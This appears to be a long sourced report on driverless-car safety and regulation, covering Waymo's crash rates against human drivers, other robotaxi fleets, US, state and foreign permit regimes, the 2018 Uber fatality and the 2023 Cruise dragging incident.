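That left 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars in driverless operation. Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, so they crashed 1.28 times per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, almost the same as the 82 percent Waymo calculates by adding unreported human crashes.

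| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

The table uses the Austin difference from the IIHS summary; the study itself gives 3 percent. Neither figure means much, because two crashes in about 560,000 miles are consistent with any true rate from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles.

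San Francisco's smaller reduction is based on 25 crashes, and an exact confidence interval puts it between 4 and 58 percent. The human benchmark there covers the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo did much of its driving on dense city streets, where everyone crashes more often. When Waymo weights the benchmark toward the streets its cars use, San Francisco has the highest human injury rate of its five areas and one of the largest reductions, at 90 percent. The choice of benchmark probably explains much of the difference between the two estimates, but the analyses also cover different years and kinds of crash.

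The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of third-party liability claims. According to Jang's paper on insurance pricing, Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Its rate of property-damage claims was 88 percent lower than that of all human-driven vehicles in the same areas, and its rate of bodily-injury claims was 92 percent lower. With only two injury claims, the second figure is uncertain, and an exact interval puts the reduction between about 71 and 99 percent. The study isn't fully independent because Waymo took part, but the claims came from people seeking money from the company.

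### Deaths

At least two people have died in crashes involving driverless cars in the United States, both in 2025. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in any company's reports up to the end of 2024.

In two crashes in 2025, another vehicle hit a Waymo car from behind. In January a car travelling at about 95 mph hit several vehicles waiting at a San Francisco intersection, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a 27-year-old, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks robot accidents. In September a motorcyclist ran into a Waymo car that was turning into a parking lot, and the impact threw the rider into the path of another car, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*.

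Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a significant difference. A rough calculation supports this. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, with about a 6 percent chance of two or fewer. The record therefore favors Waymo but isn't conclusive, and an unnoticed third death would weaken it. The human rate also covers whole urban areas, including faster roads than those Waymo mostly uses.

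With two deaths, RAND's test requires 578 million miles, up from 275 million with none. At 6 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that distance around the middle of 2027 if nobody else died. This is a hard test for a fleet because RAND's benchmark is deaths per mile driven by all vehicles, while the fleet's count includes every death in a crash involving one of its cars.

The two deaths also suggest that Waymo's count of three serious crashes may be too low. Teoh and colleagues list two driverless Waymo crashes with serious injuries up to the end of 2024. In June 2026, the driver of a speeding SUV was seriously injured after hitting a stopped Waymo car in Scottsdale, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Together with the two deaths, that makes at least five serious crashes.

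The difference probably comes from Waymo's definition. Waymo includes a crash in this category only if a police report rates an injury as incapacitating or fatal, and it lists the outcome as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Companies use their own judgment in calling an injury "serious" in a federal report. Counting all five crashes would lower the reduction from 95 to 91 percent, with an interval that starts at 80 percent. The difference from human drivers would remain statistically significant unless Waymo had missed about 40 serious crashes.

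Serious crashes have continued since June. On 16 November 2026 a fast-moving car hit one of two Waymo cars that had stopped at a Phoenix intersection, leaving one person with life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis*.

### Who hits whom

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types in 576 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes. This comparison doesn't require mileage, so it can include companies that don't publish theirs. A language model sorted the crashes into federal categories using the companies' descriptions.

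Under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried, crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path and single-vehicle crashes both made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The driverless share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share for turning crashes and 0.19 to 0.56 times for single-vehicle crashes. In rear-end crashes, human drivers hit another vehicle as often as they are hit. Driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended.

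The mix of crash types can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall, but Jang's results are consistent with Waymo's rates by crash type. The finding about turns is the less certain of the two because the model's labels matched the federal data's coded fields on crash type only 74 percent of the time, and those fields can't confirm how well it identified turning crashes.

Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's reports on 78 driverless crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In 12, someone hit a stopped Waymo car from another direction, and in 12 others, someone hit a moving one. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo car, and in four the responsibility was mixed or unclear.

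Waymo's likely mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025 a routing error sent a car onto a freeway it wasn't approved for, and it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. Two minutes later an SUV tried to get around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's published rates leave out crashes like this because they count only those in which something touched the Waymo car. Police data on human drivers leave them out too. A car that tends to stop in awkward places could therefore cause more of these crashes than a human driver does, and neither set of figures would show it.

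### Objections to the comparison

One fair criticism is that the data come from the companies. Waymo supplies the mileage and writes the crash descriptions, and Jang found evidence that the wording matters. In 26 crashes, the location of the damage showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the language model classified only 7 of them that way from the companies' descriptions. Jang therefore relied on the coded damage fields for that question.

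A company would find it harder to hide injury crashes than to describe them favorably. The law requires companies to report them, other people know about them, and NHTSA checks the reports against police records, complaints and the press. The gap in injury crashes would disappear only if Waymo had inflated its mileage more than fivefold or concealed over 800 crashes. Waymo also reports its California mileage to the state's utilities commission. Independent mileage checks would still be useful, and other companies may have been less open.

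Waymo and IIHS both leave freeways out of the human benchmark, which makes the comparison fairer because Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways throughout the IIHS study. But the results don't apply to freeways, where 22 percent of the human crashes in the study areas happened. Waymo says it still has too few freeway miles to compare. Because its cars have had trouble with construction zones, good results on city streets are not enough to assume good results on freeways.

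A stronger objection is that many of the driverless cars that crash are empty, so they have no occupants to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes involved an empty car, and Jang puts the share for all companies at 52 percent. Only 6 of those 31 crashes caused more than property damage, compared with 15 of the 33 with people aboard. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone.

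Empty trips don't explain the lower number of crashes. Teoh and colleagues' 68 percent reduction includes crashes in which nobody was hurt. Crashes that set off an airbag are 82 percent rarer, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. An injury to a pedestrian also counts the same whether or not the car is empty.

Empty miles expose other people to risk without moving passengers, so a stricter comparison divides Waymo's crashes by only the miles with a rider. If 48 percent of its miles were empty everywhere, as in California, Waymo would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a rider, still 66 percent below the human rate. This estimate is harsh on Waymo because human taxi drivers also cover miles between fares.

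Weather makes little difference to the existing comparison. Waymo's main cities get almost no snow, but the human benchmark comes from the same places. Waymo can take its cars off the road in a storm while people keep driving, but only 5 percent of the human crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads. Dropping all of them and keeping Waymo's own wet-road crashes would reduce its advantage from 68 to 67 percent. The results don't show how the cars would perform in a city with snowy winters, such as Boston.

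The human benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, and people in old cars. That is the right benchmark for deciding whether replacing today's drivers would reduce injuries, but it is less useful to a sober, careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi. Swiss Re partly addressed this by comparing Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were still 86 percent for property-damage claims and 90 percent for injury claims.

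Nobody can calculate a similar rate for sober, attentive drivers, because no source records how many miles they drive. To match Waymo, they would have to cause far fewer crashes than average, with 82 percent of human injury crashes coming from everyone else. But in Waymo's simulated emergencies, its car did only slightly better than an attentive driver, so its advantage over a good driver is probably much smaller than over the average one.

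Crash rates also leave out dangerous behavior that hasn't yet hurt anyone, such as passing stopped school buses. In November 2026 federal regulators were investigating whether Waymo's software fix had worked, after reports that its cars were still passing stopped buses, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

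Most other operators publish either too few miles or too few crash details for a fair comparison.

| Operator | What is public about crashes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 50 police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024, 41 of them driverless | Comparable mileage |
| Zoox | 10 police-reportable crashes to the end of 2024; five injury crashes from August 2025 to mid-March 2026 | Comparable mileage |
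| Tesla | 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026, 24 of them driverless | Official mileage and, in many reports, the description |
| Apollo Go (China) | A few crashes in the press | Official crash data |

Cruise, a General Motors company, stopped driverless operation in October 2023. Of its 41 driverless crashes, 29 percent were side-on collisions, compared with 17 percent of Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Cruise car was or may have been the main contributor in 22 percent of its crashes, compared with 16 percent for Waymo. But Cruise drove mostly in San Francisco, and without its mileage, we can't tell from these figures whether it crashed more often than Waymo.

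Researchers can also accidentally leave Cruise out of the data. When a car is driverless, Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that a search for "none" in the 2021 to 2024 reports returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs a small service. Some of its five injury crashes involved cars with a test driver aboard. In one of the five, a driver said the Zoox car had hit his hand, but Zoox said its video showed no contact.

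Public information allows a crude estimate of Tesla's crash rate. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles through September 2026. That is about 12 per million miles, with an exact interval of roughly 8 to 18. Jang's pricing paper lists 648 reported Waymo crashes in 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million. Part of that count was collected under an older rule that required companies to report more minor contacts.

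This suggests that Tesla's robotaxis crash more often than Waymo's, but the evidence is weak. Motorhead is a newsletter critical of Tesla, the mileage is approximate, and the fleets drive in different places. Most reported crashes are minor, and a single driverless crash that sent someone to hospital is not enough to estimate an injury rate. Understanding AI found that Tesla had redacted most of the important details, including the descriptions, from its reports up to March 2026.

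Some crash descriptions have since become readable. Motorhead found five Tesla robotaxi crashes in which a remote employee was driving the car, not just assisting it. Three of them happened after the company began removing its safety monitors in January 2026. Counting such crashes against the software would be unfair, but leaving them out would hide a risk of the service, since in four of the five the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself.

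Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, the largest known total other than Waymo's. The Chinese government publishes no crash data, and Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove posts about self-driving cars crashing or having problems. Apollo Go's few publicized crashes are therefore not evidence that it is safe.

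## Permits and how much time they added

Waymo's executives approved its driverless service, and in Phoenix the company needed almost no other approval. Arizona did not require proof of safety before the cars carried passengers, so permits explain very little of the fifteen years between the 2005 desert race and the first driverless service open to the public. Permits mattered more in later cities. In California, Waymo spent about 14 months waiting for agencies to decide two of its applications, and New York still has no rules that would allow anyone to run a driverless taxi.

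### Federal rules for the car, state rules for driving

NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover things like brakes, lights, mirrors and crash protection. Under self-certification, the maker certifies that its car meets the standards and can sell it without the agency's approval. NHTSA investigates if a certified car appears not to meet them. By contrast, a company can't sell a medicine until a regulator has judged the evidence.

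States decide who may drive and on what terms, through licenses, registration, insurance and traffic law, while federal standards cover the vehicle. This division works for ordinary cars because the car and the driver are separate. In a driverless car, the software is both part of the vehicle and the driver, and federal standards don't test how well it drives. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for a hand or foot brake control in cars that no human will ever drive, while keeping the required stopping distances. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, quotes the agency as calling whether such a car brakes at the right moment "an independent question".

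A company that adds driving software to a car with a steering wheel and pedals can meet the federal standards without asking for permission. Waymo did this with its minivans and Jaguars, so federal law delayed it only a little.

### Cars without a steering wheel

Cars without manual controls are harder to put on the road because several standards assume a human driver, but NHTSA can grant exemptions. A demonstration exemption lets a company run noncompliant cars for research or display, but not charge fares. Between 2016 and 2025 the agency issued these for more than 460 imported vehicles, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). It didn't offer them for American-built cars until April 2025. A commercial exemption allows fares, but the agency must first take public comment and find that the exemption serves the public interest. The law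 also caps each maker at 2,500 exempt vehicles a year.

Zoox certified in July 2022 that its carriage-style robotaxi, which has no controls for a human, already met federal safety standards and so needed no exemption. NHTSA opened an investigation in March 2023, and Zoox eventually agreed to stop making the claim, according to Gear Live (2026). Zoox received a demonstration exemption in August 2025 and applied in September for a commercial one covering parts of eight standards. NHTSA granted the commercial exemption on 30 July 2026, for 2,500 vehicles a year over two years. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* lists some of the conditions: trained remote assistants must always be available, the cars may not run in bad weather, and Zoox must be able to halt the whole fleet if NHTSA orders it.

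Four years passed between Zoox's self-certification and federal permission to charge fares. NHTSA's review of the commercial application took about ten months, and the dispute over whether Zoox needed an exemption took up most of the rest. NHTSA admits that its reviews were slow. It used to set one fixed list of conditions for a vehicle's whole life, which works better for a part like a new headlight than for software that changes every few months. It now sets initial conditions and revises them as the cars develop.

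Tesla has taken the route that Zoox abandoned by certifying that its Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, meets every standard. It began commercial service with the car on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into the certification the next day (Condon, 2026, *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*). The inquiry covers about 1,000 cars, according to WardsAuto. If Tesla prevails, the 2,500 cap won't apply to it, which Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) calls a potentially huge advantage over Zoox. The dispute may not last long, because NHTSA is rewriting the standards that assume a human driver.

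### California's sequence of permits

A company that wants to run robotaxis in California needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where its cars may drive. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers and whether the company may charge for rides.

A 2012 law required the California DMV to write rules for the testing and public use of self-driving cars by the start of 2015. The rules that allowed cars with nobody inside took effect on 2 April 2018, more than three years late. By then, Waymo was already running cars in Arizona with no one in the driver's seat.

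| Date | Permit Waymo received | What it allowed | Time since the previous permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | DMV, testing with a driver | Test drives with a safety driver | |
| October 2018 | DMV, driverless testing | Test drives with nobody in the car | About 4 years |
| July 2019 | CPUC, pilot with a driver | Free rides with a safety driver | 9 months |
| 30 September 2021 | DMV, deployment | Commercial use with a safety driver | About 27 months |
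| 28 February 2022 | CPUC, deployment with a driver | Paid rides with a safety driver | 5 months |
| 18 November 2022 | CPUC, driverless pilot | Free driverless rides | 9 months |
| 10 August 2023 | CPUC, driverless deployment | Paid driverless rides | 9 months |

The DMV dates come from California DMV (2021). Waymo's 2021 permit covered only cars with safety drivers (Hawkins, *Cruise gets the green light to give driverless rides to passengers*). By the time Waymo applied to charge for driverless rides, in December 2022, the DMV had extended the permit to driverless cars.

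Waymo took four years and nine months to move from driverless testing to paid driverless rides, and agency review took up only part of that time. Waymo had applied for driverless testing by 24 April 2018, according to F&I and Showroom's *Waymo Applies for Calif. Driverless Vehicle Testing* (2018), and got the permit about six months later. It asked the commission for the final permit, which covered paid driverless rides, on 12 December 2022 and got it 241 days later. The two waits total about 14 of the 64 months between the 2018 rules and the 2023 vote. The other 50 months include Waymo's own preparation, the agencies' handling of the other permits, and a period when the commission had no way to approve fares. The commission created a program for approving them only on 20 November 2020, six weeks after Waymo opened its Phoenix service to the public. Waymo applied for the final permit 25 months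 after that program was created.

Cruise moved faster than Waymo under the same rules. It received its driverless testing permit in October 2020, two years after Waymo, and in June 2022 the commission gave it the first permit to charge for driverless rides. Getting from the testing permit to the permit to charge took Cruise 20 months and Waymo 57. Cruise asked for less, since its cars could drive only at night in parts of San Francisco, at up to 30 mph. Getting permits quickly was also a poor sign of readiness, because the state suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023. Still, a company willing to start with a limited service could have offered paid driverless rides in San Francisco more than a year before Waymo did.

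In March 2025, 30 companies had permits to test in California with a safety driver, six had permits to test without one, and only three had deployment permits, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025). Those three included Mercedes-Benz, for daytime freeway driving at up to 40 mph, and Nuro, which makes delivery robots. These numbers alone don't show which companies the rules held back and which had cars that weren't good enough to apply.

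### What the agencies checked

Under its 2018 rules, California's DMV relied heavily on the company's word. To get a deployment permit, a manufacturer had to describe its operating area, show evidence of $5 million in insurance or a bond, and certify that it had tested its cars and was satisfied that they were safe.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) mainly reviewed paperwork about passengers. In *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), its staff checked that Waymo's application was complete and that its safety plan covered matters such as hostile people near the car and how riders could contact the company. The commission had declined in 2020 to set performance thresholds, and it left judgments about the car's driving to the DMV.

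San Francisco's transport agencies protested, asking the commission to keep the cars out of downtown and rush hours, cap the fleet's growth and publish data on cars that stopped in traffic. Staff ruled the protest invalid because it rested on policy objections and reopened a decision the commission had already made. They extended the comment period by four weeks anyway, released a draft approval in May 2023 and took three more months to bring it to a vote. *California Approves Autonomous Cars Over Local Concerns* (Ionescu, 2023) reports that the commission approved the permits for Waymo and Cruise by three votes to one after six and a half hours of public comment.

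Waymo and Cruise could already give free driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). The eight-month wait therefore delayed fares, and probably fleet growth, but it didn't keep driverless cars off the streets. Commissioner John Reynolds believed the technology could make roads safer, but he acknowledged that even after the wait the commission lacked the data to compare the cars' safety with that of human drivers, according to the CPUC.

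### Phoenix, San Francisco and Austin

Different states had different rules while the same companies were trying to launch, which makes a rough natural experiment.

| City | What the state required | First paid driverless rides for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | A written statement that the car obeys traffic law and can stop safely by itself | October 2020 (Waymo) |
| San Francisco | Separate permits from two agencies | June 2022 (Cruise, at night); August 2023 (Waymo) |
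| Austin | Registration, insurance, a data recorder and compliance with traffic law | December 2022 (Cruise); March 2025 (Waymo) |
| New York City | No legal route | None |

Austin got robotaxi service later than Phoenix, which suggests that permits were not the main obstacle. Texas legalized driverless cars in 2017 and barred its cities from adding their own rules. Google had made its first driverless trip in Austin in 2015. Yet Waymo closed its Austin operation in 2019, came back in 2023, and opened paid rides there 19 months after it did in San Francisco. Cruise also reached San Francisco before Austin.

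The likelier explanation is that each new city needed engineers, maps, depots and cars, and the companies had to choose where to use them. San Francisco had dense demand for taxis and was close to both companies' headquarters, and these advantages seem to have outweighed the extra paperwork. Permits also can't explain the three years between Waymo's first driverless tests in the Phoenix suburbs and its opening to the public, because no Arizona agency was delaying the opening.

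One weakness of this comparison is that the companies chose where to start. Phoenix has wide streets and little rain as well as permissive rules, and nobody can say which mattered most to Waymo. If California had allowed driverless testing in 2015, Waymo might have started there, but the harder streets could have cancelled out the time gained. The comparison also covers only two companies in three cities. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that permits caused most of the delay, but not to estimate how many months different rules would have saved.

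### Rules rewritten in 2025 and 2026

Texas and California have both tightened their rules. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to get authorization from the state's motor vehicle department before running driverless cars commercially. Companies still certify their own cars, including that a car can reach a safe stop if its system fails. But the department can now suspend an authorization if the cars endanger the public, a power the state lacked under its 2017 law.

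California's April 2026 rules go further. According to the California DMV, companies must test with a safety driver and then without one before applying for deployment, and cars of ordinary weight must cover at least 50,000 miles in each testing phase. Companies must also submit a safety case covering at least 14 areas. The department will judge its substance and may hire outside experts to help. It can refuse a car that poses an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules leave undefined, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

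The mileage minimum won't delay anyone much. Ten cars that each drive 200 miles a day would cover 100,000 miles in 50 days, and Waymo's fleet drives that far in about three hours. The minimum is also weak evidence of safety. Even 100,000 miles without a crash would rule out only crash rates above about one in 33,000 miles, while human drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles. Most of the evidence will have to come from the safety case, and the time that adds will depend on how closely the department reviews it.

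Expansion could become slower because seven kinds of change, including a change in the days of operation, now need a modified permit, which can require more test miles and documents. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported that Waymo had hoped to welcome its first San Diego riders in mid-2026, and Aere's *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (2026) reported that it got the last approval it needed in August. The department also gained the power to limit a fleet's size or speed, or the weather or places it drives in, without stopping it. Kelety reported that the department's order against Waymo of 11 November 2026 applied only to freeways.

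In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary program for driverless cars, citing comments suggesting that few companies would join and safety advocates' view that a voluntary program was too weak. The agency is funding a three-year, $5 million effort to develop performance standards, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, so a federal test of driving ability is still years away.

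Congress has been trying to write a national law since at least 2017, when the House passed a SELF DRIVE Act that died in the Senate. A House panel advanced a new bill of the same name by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, after Debbie Dingell, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, withdrew her support, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). The bill would stop states from banning the sale of a self-driving vehicle if its maker had developed a safety case that met the bill's requirements (Sidley, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). By summer 2026 the effort appeared to have stalled.

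### New York

New York is the clearest case of a legal barrier. Companies need city and state approval even to test, and Waymo's 2025 permit required a human operator in the car. In February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal that would have allowed robotaxis outside New York City, according to IT之家's *纽约叫停自动驾驶出租车扩张计划，Waymo 表示失望* (2026). In *New York City has defeated Waymo* (2026), Popa attributes the deadlock in the city to the mayor, the taxi lobby and labor unions.

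Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Bloomberg that the company can sometimes go from mapping a city to offering paid rides within months, but that progress is much slower where a city or state has no rules, according to Claims Journal. Waymo has an interest in saying so, but the history supports it. Waymo got through California's demanding permit process, but more testing would not have won it approval in New York, which had no such process to complete.

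A company can still put cars on New York's streets by keeping a person responsible for the driving. In September 2026 Tesla was testing Cybercabs there with a steering wheel and someone behind it. Khalifeh (2026) reported in *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* that the city's transportation department called the system "supervised" and said it needed no permit.

### Britain, Germany and China

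Germany legalized Level 4 cars in regular service in July 2021, well before most countries. A federal authority approves the vehicle, the relevant state approves the operating area, and a person must supervise the cars remotely. Service did not follow quickly. Volkswagen's trial in Hamburg still used safety drivers in 2025, and Waymo did not announce until August 2026 that it would begin mapping a German city and testing there with drivers, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

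Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. The government must authorize a car as self-driving before it can be used as one, and the car must be as safe as a careful and competent human driver. A company then takes over legal responsibility for the driving from the person in the seat. The government planned to allow small pilots of taxi-like services from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

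In China, city governments issued permits for set districts, hours and numbers of cars. Baidu began charging for driverless rides in August 2022, with five cars each in Wuhan and Chongqing, 22 months after Waymo opened in Phoenix. Officials expanded the permits as the service grew. Case-by-case approval can thus be quick when a government wants the industry, but without public crash data, outsiders can't tell how the speed affected safety.

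These systems may converge. In June 2026 a United Nations body approved a global regulation for automated driving, with support from the United States, China, the European Union and Britain. The regulation has no legal force in the United States until NHTSA writes it into its own rules.

### Too slow or too permissive

Supporters of driverless cars argue that every month of waiting leaves people exposed to worse drivers. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, blames the delay on the industry that profits from car accidents. Up to June 2026, Waymo's cars had 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. At 6 million miles a week, delaying the whole fleet by a week would mean about 19 more injury crashes, assuming humans would drive those miles instead.

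The same calculation gives a very different answer for 2023. Waymo took 27 months to drive its first million rider-only miles. If earlier permission to charge fares had let it drive another million during the eight-month wait, that would have prevented about three injury crashes, and nobody could have known that then because the record was too short. The complaint was weak when California was deciding on Waymo but has become much stronger since, especially against places like New York that have no process. It is weaker for companies without Waymo's record.

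Critics object that the companies experimented on people without their consent. The commission's rules required consent from passengers in driverless cars, but not from others on the road, such as cyclists. According to SFMTA, San Francisco's transportation agency, driverless cars had impeded firefighters and other emergency crews in the city more than 50 times by 7 August 2023, in some cases by driving over hoses. SFMTA also said the commission approved Waymo's permit without any condition on such incidents. Most of the traffic blockages the city had documented earlier did not involve Waymo, but the city lacked the mileage data to tell whether Waymo's cars performed better or there were just fewer of them.

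Defenders can reply that the public consented through the legislators who passed the 2012 law, and that learner drivers also practice on public roads. But a learner drives only one car and has to pass a test that someone else sets. The better answer to the critics would have been a public record of crashes, stoppages and miles, with permits that expanded as the record grew. San Francisco asked for roughly that in 2023, and California adopted some of it three years later. The state now requires reports on immobilized cars, and emergency officials can order a fleet to clear an area within two minutes.

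Cities still can't refuse driverless cars. San Francisco took its complaints about Waymo to Washington after traffic jams on the Fourth of July and failures during a power cut (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). A bill before Congress would reduce the power states and cities have over driverless cars.

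## Serious accidents and public trust

Arizona barred Uber from testing self-driving cars on its roads in March 2018 after one of the company's cars killed a pedestrian. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 after a Cruise car badly injured a pedestrian. Neither company recovered its position, while Waymo continued to operate in both states.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

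On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving the car, a Volvo, at 39 mph, with a safety driver at the wheel. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

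The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Staying still, or along the next lane |
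| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's safety drivers told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. The software also discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was walking steadily toward the car's lane.

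Uber was worried about false alarms, so its software kept the car from braking hard. If avoiding a crash required braking at more than 7 meters per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 meters per second cubed, the software waited one second before acting and did not alert the driver. If the crash was still unavoidable within those limits, the car only slowed gently and sounded an alert. It would not brake hard just to soften the impact. In Tempe, the wait began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended 0.2 seconds before impact.

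Within Uber's limits, a car at that speed needs about 135 feet to stop. The car was about 150 feet away 2.5 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction then would have left just enough room. When the software recognized the danger, about 70 feet remained. Police measurements of the road imply that full braking would have used nearly all of that distance. The car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

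The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking. Uber switched it off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its emergency braking on, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

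The safety driver was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash and looked up about a second before impact. She steered 0.02 seconds before the collision and braked 0.7 seconds after it. In a test at the same place and time of day, a police officer could see a person in dark clothing with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

Uber had made this lapse more likely. In autumn 2017 it cut each car's crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It rarely checked the cabin video, although it had already caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phone use. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors.

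### How Uber lost its program

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor ordered it to suspend testing there a week later. The company closed its Tempe operation in May. Uber resumed testing on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, 20 months after the crash, Uber was still testing only on that loop. It sold the unit that ran the tests to Aurora, a self-driving company, in December 2020.

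Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Streetsblog USA (2019). The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Engineers fixed the faults fairly quickly. They removed the one-second wait, made the software keep an object's history and left Volvo's braking system on. When Uber reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, the car recognized Herzberg from 290 feet and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself on a scene it already knew, so the result is weak evidence of how the car would handle other situations. Most of the delay came after the software fix, while Uber rebuilt its safety organization and tested at low speed.

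### The Cruise accident and the missing 20 feet

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman at a San Francisco intersection, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, according to Cruise, and it did not detect that anyone was under the car. Pulling over is normally a safe response to a minor crash because it clears the lane, but in this case it added to her injuries.

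Cruise then left the dragging out of its accounts to regulators.

- **3 October, state utilities commission.** A Cruise employee told an analyst by phone that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance.
- **3 October, NHTSA.** Cruise staff described the accident on a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems cut off that part. Cruise's written report that afternoon also omitted it. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the account in a later report, ten days after the accident.
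- **19 October, state utilities commission.** Cruise handed over the full video, two weeks after the commission had asked for footage.

The details come from the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) and the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

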